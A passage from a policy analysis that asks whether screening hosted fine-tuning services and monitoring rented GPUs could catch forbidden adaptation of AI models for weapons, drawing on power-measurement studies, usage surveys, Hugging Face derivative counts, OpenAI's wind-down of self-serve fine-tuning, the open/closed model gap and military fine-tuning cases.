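A clamp on the power cable doesn't depend on the customer's software, but the company would have to install and protect one for every GPU. It also isn't clear how well the results carry over to other hardware, since Gargiulo and Kulp measured 17 language models on one GPU, and Kimpson also used one GPU, with a model of only 168 million weights. Kimpson's system needs a clean recording of the permitted work before it can flag anything else, which would be hard to get from customers who run something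 different every day.

A single meter for the whole building would be far more practical, but it works for large training runs and probably wouldn't detect the three-hour job. When thousands of GPUs train one model, they calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, and the meter detects this rhythm. A single GPU has no others to wait for, and when Kimpson and colleagues measured one, the rhythm changed its power draw by only about 0.4 percent. In their simulated data center, one large job used 90 percent of the AI computing power, while four fine-tuning jobs shared 5 percent and counted as background noise.

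Network traffic reveals even less about small jobs, because a job on one GPU exchanges no data with other GPUs. Larger jobs do exchange data, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that traffic patterns inside a server can distinguish training from inference, since both split work among GPUs in similar ways. Baker and colleagues consider taps between servers that would record samples of the data itself, which could reveal much more unless the customer encrypts the traffic.

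None of the four measurement studies gives an accuracy figure for telling fine-tuning from pretraining, a model's initial training on an enormous body of text. The two are likely to be hard to tell apart because the GPU performs the same kinds of calculation for both, although pretraining starts from random weights and fine-tuning from trained ones. Researchers even use one to stand in for the other. The "training" that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded was fine-tuning, both full and with LoRA. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of power measurements, uses fine-tuning to represent training in general because it has the same cycle.

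The simulation by Kimpson and colleagues assumes that fine-tuning has a slower rhythm than pretraining, at 0.3 to 0.7 cycles a second compared with 0.5 to 1.5. These ranges overlap, and they are assumptions taken from an earlier model of data-center power, not measurements of customers' jobs. The researchers warn that their detector would also react to fine-tuning that the rules allow.

The size of the job is probably a better clue. Three hours on one GPU is far too little to pretrain a leading model, so a job that small must be fine-tuning, an experiment or the training of a small model. But size doesn't help if the rule concerns small jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the line between training and inference may no longer be a reliable basis for rules as fine-tuning becomes more powerful and the two become more alike.

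### Why a perfect classifier wouldn't reveal the purpose

If these problems were solved and a rental company could identify every fine-tuning job without error, that would be enough to enforce some rules. For example, if a data center had permission to run finished models but not to train any, a single detected job would be a violation, whatever the customer wanted the model for.

A ban on adapting models for weapons is different because it allows most fine-tuning. The contractor with the attack drone and the firm that counts excavators for investors might both tune the same vision model with the same program, each on 2,000 pictures of the same size. Their GPUs would perform the same sequence of calculations in the same time, and the power readings would be practically identical. The jobs differ only in what the pictures show and where the outlines are, and the classifier has no access to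 either. An inspector would have to rely on the customer's identity, which a front company can disguise.

In the earlier example of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, the AI auditor left about 111 for a person to review. A perfect classifier at a GPU rental company would label all 10,000 as fine-tuning, which would not narrow down the jobs to review.

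## How much adaptation passes through hosted services

An inspector could learn much more from a hosted fine-tuning service than from a GPU rental company, but only about the jobs customers send to the service. Nobody seems to have published a total for how much fine-tuning these services handle. The closest substitutes are two surveys of people who build AI software. Among respondents who fine-tune models or are preparing to, a little over 40 percent in one survey and about 30 percent in the other use a managed or bought service. The share of fine-tuning jobs or computing time that goes through such services could be very different.

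### What to count

Suppose that in one month customers run 990 jobs on hosted services and 10 on rented GPUs. Each hosted job uses one GPU for one hour, or one GPU-hour, and each rented job uses 100 GPUs for ten hours, or 1,000 GPU-hours. Hosted services then handle 99 percent of the jobs but only 9 percent of the GPU-hours (990 of 10,990).

Two more measures require further assumptions. Suppose the hosted jobs came from 90 customers. Each tried eleven versions of a model and kept the best one, which now produces 10 million tokens a month. Suppose also that ten companies made one rented run each, and that their models are used in popular products and each produce 500 million tokens a month.

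| Measure | Hosted services | Rented GPUs | Hosted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 990 | 10 | 99% |
| Customers | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Tokens that the tuned models produce in a month | 900 million | 5 billion | 15% |
| GPU-hours | 990 | 10,000 | 9% |

All four rows describe the same month, but a hosted service could quote the first row to seem important to a regulator or the last to avoid scrutiny.

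An inspector would probably care most about how much capability customers gain, which has no common unit. Stanford's $5 job nearly doubled a model's accuracy, while a run of 1,000 GPU-hours might only make a chatbot more polite. EdgeRunner's 40-odd runs count as 40 jobs but served one product. If the contractor's drone model were one of the 990 hosted jobs, it would make up 0.1 percent of all jobs and less than 0.01 percent of the GPU-hours, but an inspector might care about it more than the other 999 jobs combined.

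### What OpenAI and Microsoft have reported

In April 2024, OpenAI gave a rare public figure in *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program*: thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models since the company opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. Even assuming almost 10,000 organizations and only 200,000 models, the average organization trained about 20 models in eight months. Few organizations need 20 different models, so most of these were probably experiments and second attempts. The number of tuned models therefore greatly overstates the number of distinct tasks people were tuning for.

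The same announcement describes customers of very different sizes. The job site Indeed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain to job seekers why a vacancy might suit them. The tuned model needed less instruction, so its prompts were 80 percent shorter. Indeed went from sending fewer than one million messages a month to about 20 million. A count of fine-tuning jobs gives Indeed's model no more weight than an abandoned experiment.

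Some of the largest projects never went through the self-serve system. OpenAI's researchers spent weeks with the South Korean operator SK Telecom tuning GPT-4 for customer service in Korean. They also worked with Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, to alter every step of the training process and add the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of case law. That is a thousand times as much data as in the three-hour job described earlier. OpenAI's staff work on the customer's problem in projects like these, so the company presumably knows far more about the purpose than it would from an uploaded file.

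Microsoft's figure is more recent and measures token usage instead. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), an employee's post on the company's blog, reported that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through tuned versions of those two models. Even if that means only two trillion tokens spread across just under 1,000 customers, the average is about 2 billion tokens each, or roughly 1.5 billion English words. That is enough to indicate that customers are using the models for real work.

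The two figures can't be added because OpenAI counted everyone who had trained a model, while Microsoft counted customers who use two models on its cloud. Both companies were also advertising. OpenAI was promoting new features, and Microsoft was trying to attract customers from a competitor. Neither reported GPU-hours, so their figures can't fill in the last row of the table, even for their own services.

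### Models that anyone can download

The most visible evidence of adaptation outside hosted services is the number of models on Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected data on all 1.86 million models that the site held at the time, but found only about 191,000 recorded links between a model and a fine-tuned version of it, about a tenth of the number of models.

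The other 90 percent includes base models, merged models and quantized copies, which store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 18 direct descendants. Five were fine-tuned versions and the rest were quantized copies, which add no new knowledge to the original.

However, 191,000 undercounts fine-tuned models. It leaves out adapters, which Hugging Face lists separately, although LoRA adapters are among the most common products of fine-tuning. It also misses the many models whose uploaders didn't record which model they started from. About a third of the models had no description.

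How much the definition matters is clear from the counts for Alibaba's Qwen models:

- In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or over 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag.
- In August, Hugging Face's next report gave 151,448, according to Constellation Research, with 180 to 210 new ones arriving each day.
- In the same month, Alibaba put the number at more than 300,000, as Fortune (2026) reported.

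The two August figures differ by a factor of two. Both include copies and repackaged files, so neither measures fine-tuning alone.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) filters more strictly. It counts a derivative only if the uploader has named its base model, the base is one of about 1,500 language models on the report's list, and the derivative has more than five downloads. It leaves out files that only repackage a model for use on a personal computer. Spam still distorted the data for June 2024.

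In their results, Qwen's share of each month's new derivatives rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026, while that of Meta's models fell to 11 percent from a peak of 44 percent. These shares could help an inspector decide which base models to study first, but they don't show who ran the training, because a Qwen derivative looks the same whether it came from Together AI or from a student's own GPU.

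Most published models also get very little use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that 851,000 of the 1.88 million models then on the site accounted for 97.6 percent of downloads. The other million or so had fewer than 200 downloads each. Like the hundreds of thousands of models at OpenAI, many of these are probably experiments.

It would be a mistake to treat Hugging Face as the non-hosted side of the market and compare its total with OpenAI's. Whether someone publishes a model and where they trained it are separate matters, as these examples illustrate:

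| | Weights published | Weights kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a hosted service | A researcher tunes Llama on Tinker, downloads the adapter and uploads it to Hugging Face | An insurer tunes GPT-4.1 at OpenAI |
| Trained on rented or owned GPUs | A student tunes Qwen on a university cluster and uploads the result | The contractor tunes a model for an attack drone |

Hugging Face's figures cover only the left-hand column. They exclude models that customers fine-tuned at OpenAI, because the weights never leave the company. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own claims files has little reason to publish the resulting model, and a weapons developer has even less reason to do so.

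The adaptation in the bottom right-hand corner matters most to an inspector and leaves the least evidence. As Lambert and Brand point out, a company can download a model once to its own machines and never return to the public version. If the contractor does this and then tunes the model fifty times, Hugging Face records only one download of the base model, among hundreds of millions.

### What researchers use

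Scientists usually say in their papers how they trained a model, which makes those papers better evidence of adaptation. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, covers the most-cited papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned any of eight families of open-weight models, including GPT-2, Llama and Qwen. In 258 of about 550 papers, researchers used a model in a way that required access to its weights, and in 174 of those they fine-tuned it.

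None of the 129 papers in a comparison set that used the closed models GPT-4 or Claude 3 fine-tuned them. Only a targeted search found examples of closed-model fine-tuning, in eight papers that used OpenAI's service to fine-tune versions of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

The ratio of 174 papers to eight does not measure how often researchers fine-tune without a closed-model service. Miller and colleagues selected the 174 papers because the work needed model weights, and they found the other eight by a different method. The sample also leans heavily toward universities, which publish more of their work than companies do and had authors on nearly 90 percent of the open-model papers.

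Still, the direction of the result is believable, because the researchers also looked at why people wanted the weights. OpenAI's service accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data, offered few settings and showed customers little more than a few measures of training progress. Most of the papers that fine-tuned an open model used more data than that or a method OpenAI didn't offer, and scientists can't test a new training method on a service limited to existing ones.

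That reason may have weakened since then. Tinker, which lets customers write their own training methods, launched in 2025, after the last of these papers. Someone who needs an open-weight model may not need to rent GPUs to train it, so a similar study of papers from 2026 might find more work on hosted services.

### Two surveys that ask about both routes

A survey can reach people who never publish their models. In 2024–25, DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, asked respondents how they adapt AI models. Its *AI Engineering & LLMs* reports that 73 percent didn't fine-tune, 16 percent fine-tuned on a self-hosted basis, and 12 percent used a managed service. People could choose more than one answer, which may be why the shares add up to 101 percent. If few people chose both self-hosted and managed fine-tuning, a little over 40 percent of those who fine-tuned used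 a managed service.

This is the most direct comparison available, but it is weak. DataTalks.Club gives no sample size with the results, and people who answer a community's questionnaire aren't a random sample of the industry. Respondents could also have interpreted "self-hosted" differently. It probably meant rented GPUs more often than owned ones, since 39 percent of all respondents got GPUs from AWS and 12 percent had them on their own premises. A follow-up question for people who fine-tune might have settled the matter, but nobody answered it.

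In its 2025–26 survey, DataTalks.Club found that 29 percent of respondents were fine-tuning, but it didn't separate managed services from self-hosting. Apparently only 34 people answered that question, since that number would produce exactly the percentages reported. The 29 percent would then be ten people, so the small difference from the year before is not evidence of growth.

A much larger survey took place between May 16 and June 15, 2026. The investment firm Amplify Partners ran it with the software companies Notion and Vercel, and Yaron (2026), in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, presented results from 1,048 respondents. One question asked whether they had built or bought each part of their AI systems, including their "fine-tuning pipelines", the software that takes a dataset and turns it into a tuned model:

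| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Built it, or building it | 30% |
| Built it, but considered buying | 7% |
| Bought it, or buying it | 10% |
| Bought it, but considered building | 5% |
| Don't have one | 48% |

In total, 37 percent had chosen to build a pipeline and 15 percent to buy one. Buyers made up 29 percent of those with a pipeline finished or in progress.

That figure could overestimate or underestimate hosted fine-tuning, because the survey was about who made the software rather than who receives the data, which is what an inspector needs to know. A team that wrote its own program to clean data and send it to OpenAI might say it had built its pipeline, although OpenAI did the training. Tinker customers might say the same, since they write the training loop themselves. Another team could buy training software and run it on rented GPUs, without using a hosted fine-tuning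 service.

The 52 percent who reported having a pipeline also seem to include people with plans rather than working systems. In Notion's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI*, which covers the same survey, only 26 percent of respondents said they were using fine-tuning to adapt a model for their product, and 22 percent reinforcement learning. Those groups probably overlap a good deal, so many of the 52 percent must not yet have been using their pipeline.

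Yaron reports that, on another question, 17 percent of respondents said they used open-weight models that their own team had fine-tuned. If all of them were among the 26 percent who use fine-tuning, about a third of that group was tuning something else. Some would be tuning closed models, which requires a hosted service, and others would be tuning models their team had trained from scratch. The 17 percent could have tuned their models with or without a hosted service. As a rough check, these figures are compatible with a hosted share of 30 or 40 percent, but also with a much higher one.

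Fine-tuning may be getting less common among such teams. In *The 2025 AI Engineering Report* (Yaron, 2025), 41 percent of respondents were fine-tuning the models they used, compared with 26 percent a year later. Part of the drop could come from differences in the question or the respondents. But only 10 percent of the 2026 respondents named support for fine-tuning and customization among their three main considerations in choosing a model, while 67 percent named the quality of its answers.

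The people an inspector worries about are mostly missing from these surveys. About 68 percent of the 2026 respondents worked at organizations with fewer than 100 people, and founders and chief technology officers were the largest group. An arms manufacturer is unlikely to describe its training pipeline to an investment firm. Organizations with secret data also have more reason than most to keep it on their own machines, so the hosted share of military fine-tuning is probably lower than the surveys suggest for fine-tuning in general.

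### OpenAI leaves the market

All these figures describe a market that is about to lose one of its best-known hosted services. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages, which OpenAI sets out along with the retirement dates of the models:

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | New jobs from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model |
| July 2, 2026 | New jobs from organizations that hadn't queried a tuned model in the previous 60 days |
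| January 6, 2027 | New jobs from all remaining customers |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with their tuned versions |

The last two dates are only eight days apart, so anyone who tunes GPT-4.1 on January 6 will normally be able to use the result for about a week. OpenAI first told customers that they could keep using their tuned models until it retired the base models, which seemed to give them a long time. On October 14 it announced that it would retire these four models three months later, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster schedule.

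A few large customers might remain after thousands of small ones have left. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown date. The closure applies to self-serve jobs, so OpenAI could still use its own staff to tune models for selected customers, as it did for SK Telecom.

OpenAI attributed the decision to its newer models, such as GPT-5.5. It said they follow instructions and formats much better, so customers can now get the same results more cheaply and quickly with a good prompt (email quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). A year earlier, it had recommended fine-tuning to businesses. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, one customer suspected a shortage of GPUs instead.

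OpenAI's explanation is plausible for the insurance office, because a model from late 2026 can probably write in the house style after reading a page of instructions and three sample letters. The explanation is less convincing for a model that has to recognize armored vehicles from the air, because what the model learns from 2,000 labeled pictures is hard to put into a prompt.

### Where the customers are going

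There is no good evidence on where OpenAI's customers are taking their work. Nobody has published a count, and the forum thread is mostly complaints and questions. Customers could stop fine-tuning and write prompts for a newer model, move to another hosted service, or train an open-weight model on rented GPUs. Only the last option moves fine-tuning from a hosted service to a GPU rental company.

Microsoft tried to attract some of them before OpenAI announced the closure. In February, davevoutila wrote that Azure would be the only place to tune GPT-4o from April onward and would keep tuned versions running until March 31, 2027, about eleven weeks longer than OpenAI. But Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for GPT-4o tuning after March 31, 2026, so customers who first heard of OpenAI's plans on May 7 were too late. They could still have moved to GPT-4.1 on Azure, where Microsoft's schedule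 allowed tuned versions to run for a year after training ended.

People in the industry disagree about what the closure means. Rinat Abdullin, founder of the AI consultancy BitGN, told his followers that fine-tuning is dying because it is too expensive, slow and risky compared with better prompts and tools. Forrester's *The Market Is Finally Making Fine-Tuned Models Happen* argues nearly the opposite, that the time for tuned models has come, and adds that most of them start from open-weight models.

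Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, thinks the market has split, Sawers reports, which would reconcile the two. In Voss's account, a few companies, such as the makers of the coding tools Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever, with their own specialists and GPU clusters. Everyone else has stopped changing the model and works on the prompts, tools and tests around it. Voss has a commercial interest in this view, as does Tessl, which published Sawers' article, because both sell products for the second group.

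If Voss is right, the market is moving toward the imaginary month at the start of this section, but with far fewer hosted jobs. Suppose the owners of 800 of the 990 hosted jobs switch to prompting, and the ten large runs double in size. Hosted services would still handle 95 percent of the jobs, but their share of GPU-hours would fall from 9 percent to less than 1 percent.

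## How easily an actor can go elsewhere

Customers depend on a particular hosted fine-tuning service only when they can't get the model elsewhere. If Google refuses to tune Gemini for a customer, no other provider can do it, but a customer who is refused a Qwen job can try another service, rent a GPU or use a machine in the office. How much a refusal hinders a customer therefore depends on which closed models customers can tune at all, and on how much they lose by switching to an open-weight model. In December 2026, customers can tune only a few closed models, and the strongest don't seem to be among them. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed one.

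### Closed models that customers can tune

| Maker | Models | Through whom | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google Cloud | Open |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite, Nova Lite, Nova Micro, Nova Pro | Amazon Bedrock | Open |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their mini versions | OpenAI | Only for recent users of tuned models, until January 6, 2027 |
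| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini; GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers | Microsoft Azure | Probably open for GPT-4.1, uncertain for the others |
| Anthropic | None | No one | Closed to new jobs since March 2026 |

Google has the most current offer. It provides tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which it released in November. It also provides reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. Gemini 3.5 Flash can learn from text, images, sound and video. Queries to a tuned Gemini 3 model cost 1.5 times as much as queries to the base model.

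All three are from Google's smaller, cheaper lines. Customers used to be able to tune the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one ran a production service on it. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a post on Google's developer forum, this customer pointed out that Google planned to shut the model down on June 17, 2026, and didn't yet offer supervised fine-tuning for any Gemini 3 model. A company that depends on a closed model has to stop using it when the maker shuts it down, even if there is no suitable replacement.

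The entry for Microsoft is uncertain because it is based on a schedule from February. In it, davevoutila promised existing customers that they could keep tuning GPT-4o until at least the end of September. Tuning of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini continues until Microsoft retires the base model.

Anthropic's entry is the easiest to get wrong. AWS still listed Claude 3 Haiku as tunable in July 2026, in its Oregon region only, but customers could no longer start new fine-tuning jobs on it because it had entered the "Legacy" stage there on March 10, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. According to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*, the model stopped working in Oregon on September 10 and in Canada, the last region to have it, on November 27.

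Other documents are out of date in the same way. In May, Tessl told readers that businesses leaving OpenAI could still fine-tune Claude on Bedrock, two months after AWS had stopped taking new jobs. The sample code in *Finetuning Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock* (Hershey, 2024) names the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 as the base model, although AWS doesn't list that model as tunable. An inspector who wants to know which closed models can be fine-tuned through a provider would have to ask the providers and check the answers every few months.

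Fine-tuning Claude was useful while the service was available. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) reports that fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy at sorting abusive internet comments from 81.5 to 99.6 percent, with 85 percent fewer tokens per query. Customers at first had to ask their AWS account team for access, but the service was then generally available for sixteen months from November 2024.

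The same rule about Legacy models has closed much of Bedrock's list of open-weight models. Of the seven Llama models on the list, AWS retired four in July and moved the other three to Legacy on September 30. This hardly restricts anyone, because people can download Llama and tune it elsewhere. But when AWS closed Claude 3 Haiku, nobody could tune it anywhere.

The newest models are missing from the table. AWS's *Models at a glance* shows that Bedrock customers can use Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, but AWS doesn't appear to let them tune either one. OpenAI's self-serve customers never got to tune a GPT-5 or GPT-6 model. Withholding tuning limits misuse more strictly than screening does, because it prevents all harmful tuning jobs on the company's service for that model, while the best auditor described earlier misses almost half of the harmful jobs it examines.

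The limit applies to ordinary customers, but makers can adapt their strongest models for anyone they choose. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models it had built for American national security agencies. AWS also allows for a "private arrangement" that keeps a retired model available to a particular customer. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announces that customers in regulated industries can now run Claude in their own data centers. This doesn't by itself give them the weights to train, but it lets an organization with secret data use a strong closed model on its own premises. What an actor can do with the best closed models therefore depends mostly on whether the maker agrees to work with it.

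### The gap between open-weight and closed models

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. He took the best open-weight model's score on an index that combines several benchmarks and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

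When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, the gap was 64 days. The gap grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model, so its size depends on when it is measured. At release, other well-known open-weight models trailed by between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo). Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. About three or four months is therefore a fair general estimate.

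The gap is larger for some customers and subjects. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on December 3, so a defense contractor whose government won't accept Chinese software faces a gap of about six months. On cybersecurity tasks, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. All of these figures leave out unreleased closed models.

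A customer who wants to tune a model can't choose Fable 5.2, so the relevant comparison for fine-tuning is between Kimi and the closed models in the table. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported in October that Kimi had passed even OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another index from the same testing company. GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, is far behind that level. The Gemini Flash models are much newer and may be better for particular jobs, such as answering quickly or learning from video, but Kimi is probably the stronger general model. The best model that the public can tune may well be an open-weight one.

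A customer might still prefer a closed model that it can't tune, because Fable 5.2 with a page of instructions and some examples may do the job better than a tuned Kimi. The provider would then have no training file to inspect and would have to rely on the customer's queries as evidence.

Kimi's size makes it hard to tune. It has 3 trillion weights, Franzen reports, which take up 6,000 gigabytes at two bytes each. A B200 GPU has 192 gigabytes of memory:

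6,000 / 192 ≈ 31.3

Holding the model in memory therefore takes 32 GPUs, or four standard eight-GPU machines, and training an adapter takes some additional memory. Storing the weights less precisely can cut the requirement to about a quarter. Full fine-tuning would take 250 GPUs, because the usual method stores several extra numbers for every weight, bringing the total to about 16 bytes per weight.

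Computation is less of a problem. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights but uses only about 55 billion of them for each token. One pass through the 10 million tokens of the earlier three-hour job would take 6 × 55 billion × 10 million = 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, fewer than the job with the 70-billion-weight model needed. But Ergo needs the memory of at least 12 GPUs, and somebody has to get those GPUs to work together.

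Most people use much smaller models. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and a third of all downloads are of models with 7 to 9 billion. A model of that size takes up less than 20 gigabytes, and a good desktop GPU can train an adapter for it. Its users are much more than three months behind the best closed models, but whether this gap matters depends on the task. The contractor's drone has to recognize armored vehicles on its onboard computer, so a 3-trillion-weight model would be useless to it.

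Nobody can recall these models, either. By March 2026, people had downloaded the models in Lambert and Brand's main count 2.04 billion times, six times as many as a year before. Sites other than Hugging Face, such as ModelScope, also distribute weights. If every open-weight developer stopped publishing, the gap would start to widen, but people could keep tuning the models already released.

### What the alternatives cost

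If a hosted service refuses the three-hour job described earlier, which trains an adapter for a 70-billion-weight open model on 10 million tokens, the customer can try another service, rent a GPU or use its own hardware. The estimates below are rough and assume a rental price of $5 per GPU-hour.

| Alternative | Money | Skill | Delay | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another hosted service | Much the same as before | Enough to put the data into the new provider's format | Hours or days | The new provider receives the data and the tuned model |
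| Rented GPU | $15 for one pass through the data, $45 for three | Someone who can run a training program and fix it when it fails | Days for a programmer, perhaps weeks for a beginner | The rental company has an account, a payment and the hours of use |
| Owned hardware | Almost nothing extra if the GPUs are there; otherwise several hundred thousand dollars for an eight-GPU server | The same, plus keeping the machines running | Weeks or months if the customer has to buy | Whoever sold the hardware knows who bought it |

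Renting GPUs is about as cheap as using a hosted service, so customers rarely stay with a service to save money. The main difference is that renting takes more skill. A service formats the data, chooses sensible settings and restarts the job if a machine breaks. Customers who rent GPUs have to notice for themselves when the program has run out of memory, or when the model has learned to repeat the question instead of answering it.

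This advantage is shrinking. Axolotl, the free package that EdgeRunner used, already handles much of the work, and AI models can write and fix the remaining code. Franzen says Kimi K3.1 Pro improved especially at work that involves repeated coding, debugging and revision. Someone who doesn't know how to tune an open-weight model can ask an AI model for help.

How much these costs matter varies enormously with who is paying them.

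**A small group** of four people with $10,000 and one competent programmer could easily afford the $45, and a few thousand dollars would buy them a desktop computer that can tune small models. Their scarce resource is the programmer's time. A hosted service might let them try five versions of a dataset in an afternoon, while setting up the first rented GPU could take the programmer a week. Tuning Kimi themselves would be harder. They could pay for the 32 GPUs, which cost $160 an hour at the assumed price, or $1,600 for ten hours, but training across four machines goes wrong in ways that a beginner will find hard to diagnose. They will therefore be most tempted to use a hosted service for a model of this size, if one offers it.

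A small group is also the least likely to have a backup plan, because it has no IT department to set up a cluster and no lawyer to explain which rules apply.

**A defense contractor.** A company with 2,000 employees and a few machine-learning engineers would hardly notice any of the costs in the table, except perhaps that of the server. Its delays come from procedure, since it may need its customer's permission before moving classified or restricted data anywhere, including to a fine-tuning service. For secret projects, it has probably used its own hardware or an approved government cloud from the start, and never the hosted services.

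The contractor also has contracts, export licenses, auditors and employees who might object, so a forbidden project would show up in far more places than a training file. But the government that ordered the work can keep it secret in most of those places. The contractor's civilian divisions may well use hosted services, and an engineer who transfers from one of them may keep using those services out of habit.

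**A state with its own clusters.** A government that already operates thousands of GPUs could change every weight in Kimi with 250 of them, and would only have to delay other jobs. It has specialists and can assign more. Using a foreign company's fine-tuning service would give military data to people who are subject to another country's courts, so a state has good reason to avoid one even if the company never screens a file. Screening therefore changes almost nothing for such a state. Closed models are the only thing a hosted service offers that the state can't get for itself, and if the maker is in the same country, the government can ask the maker directly.

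### Military projects with open-weight models

The public record of military fine-tuning is small and covers only projects that somebody was willing to publish or announce. There is no sign that a hosted fine-tuning service did the training in any of the three best-known cases.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion weights into ChatBIT, a tool for military dialogue and question answering. The researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the army's Academy of Military Science. They used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, and they intended the tool partly for gathering and processing intelligence. Reuters couldn't confirm the tool's capabilities or how much computing power went into it, and where the researchers did the training isn't publicly known.

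They wouldn't have needed much computing power. If each record had 500 tokens, one pass through the data would take 6 × 13 billion × 50 million = 3.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, slightly fewer than the three-hour job. The model fits on one GPU. For a university laboratory, a rental company or a military cluster, this would have been an ordinary job.

Meta's license for Llama prohibited military use at the time, and Meta called the Chinese army's use unauthorized. By then the weights had been on other people's computers for more than a year. Days later, Meta announced that it would let the American government and its contractors use Llama for national security.

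Scale AI, an American company that prepares training data, announced Defense Llama the same month. The company had tuned Meta's Llama 3 on material that included military doctrine and international humanitarian law, and offered the result to American agencies inside its platform for government customers. Scale did the tuning itself, but doesn't seem to have said whose GPUs it used.

EdgeRunner, whose model for soldiers is the best documented of the three, probably had ordinary reasons for using its own training pipeline. A company that wants to try 40 versions, change every weight and put the model on soldiers' own devices gets more from its own pipeline than from a hosted service. EdgeRunner can't have been motivated by fear of inspection, because it was advertising its work.

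None of these teams needed the best model. ChatBIT's base model was more than a year old when the researchers described their work, and gpt-oss-20b is small enough to run on a laptop. A gap of three or six months would have made no difference to either. But these are all language models for answering questions. There is no comparable public account of how an arms manufacturer trained a model that steers a weapon, which is the case an inspector would most like to know about.

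### The argument that screening is pointless

A skeptic can combine all this into a short argument:

1. Good open-weight models exist, and anyone can download them.
2. Tuning them outside a hosted service is cheap.
3. Anyone with something to hide will therefore leave the hosted services.
4. So screening on those services will catch nobody who matters.

The first premise is nearly right, because an open-weight model is good enough for most jobs that would worry an inspector, including all three of the military projects above. The objection that some actors need a closed model, and so would have to submit to its maker's checks, was stronger in 2023, when GPT-3.5 was clearly ahead of any model people could download and OpenAI let customers tune it. Today, customers can't tune the closed models that have a clear lead.

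Some actors would find it harder to switch. A company may have built its whole product around Gemini, or need a model that learns from video. Someone working on cyberattacks would lose more by using an open-weight model than someone writing training manuals would. A refusal from Google would hinder these actors, but mainly by delaying them. If the gap between open-weight models and Google's stays the same, a customer whom Google turns away will have an equally good alternative within a few months, and in many cases has one already.

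The second premise holds for money but is weaker for skill and time, at least for small groups and very large models. A service that tunes Kimi on request saves the customer from running four machines as one, and that is worth paying for. But the skeptic can answer that the required skill falls every year, while a hosted service can't become much easier to use than it already is. Leaving will probably be easier in 2028 than it is now.

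The third premise is the weakest because it assumes that people who break a rule know they are breaking it, expect someone to check, and plan accordingly, which many won't. An engineer at the contractor's company may never have heard of the treaty that forbids the model. A team with a demonstration on Friday may use the service it used last time. A small group may have only one programmer, who knows only one tool.

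No one has measured how common such carelessness is in fine-tuning, but evidence from a related field suggests that a publicly known check can keep catching people. American internet companies have openly searched for known images of child sexual abuse for more than a decade, and they still report millions of files a year, though the penalties for offenders are severe. The comparison is imperfect because many people who share such images act on impulse, whereas adapting a model for a weapon takes at least some planning.

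As an invented example, suppose 100 forbidden fine-tuning projects are attempted in a year, and 40 of them would use a hosted service if nobody checked. The services then begin screening, and everybody knows it. Of the 40 projects, 30 leave and 10 stay out of haste or ignorance. If the screening detects 56 percent of harmful jobs, as the AI auditor did in its test, it catches five or six of the ten. Perhaps another three of the 30 that left never manage to train the model on their own.

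| | Projects |
|---|---|
| Never used a hosted service | 60 |
| Left and trained elsewhere | 27 |
| Left and gave up | 3 |
| Stayed, and the check missed them | 4 or 5 |
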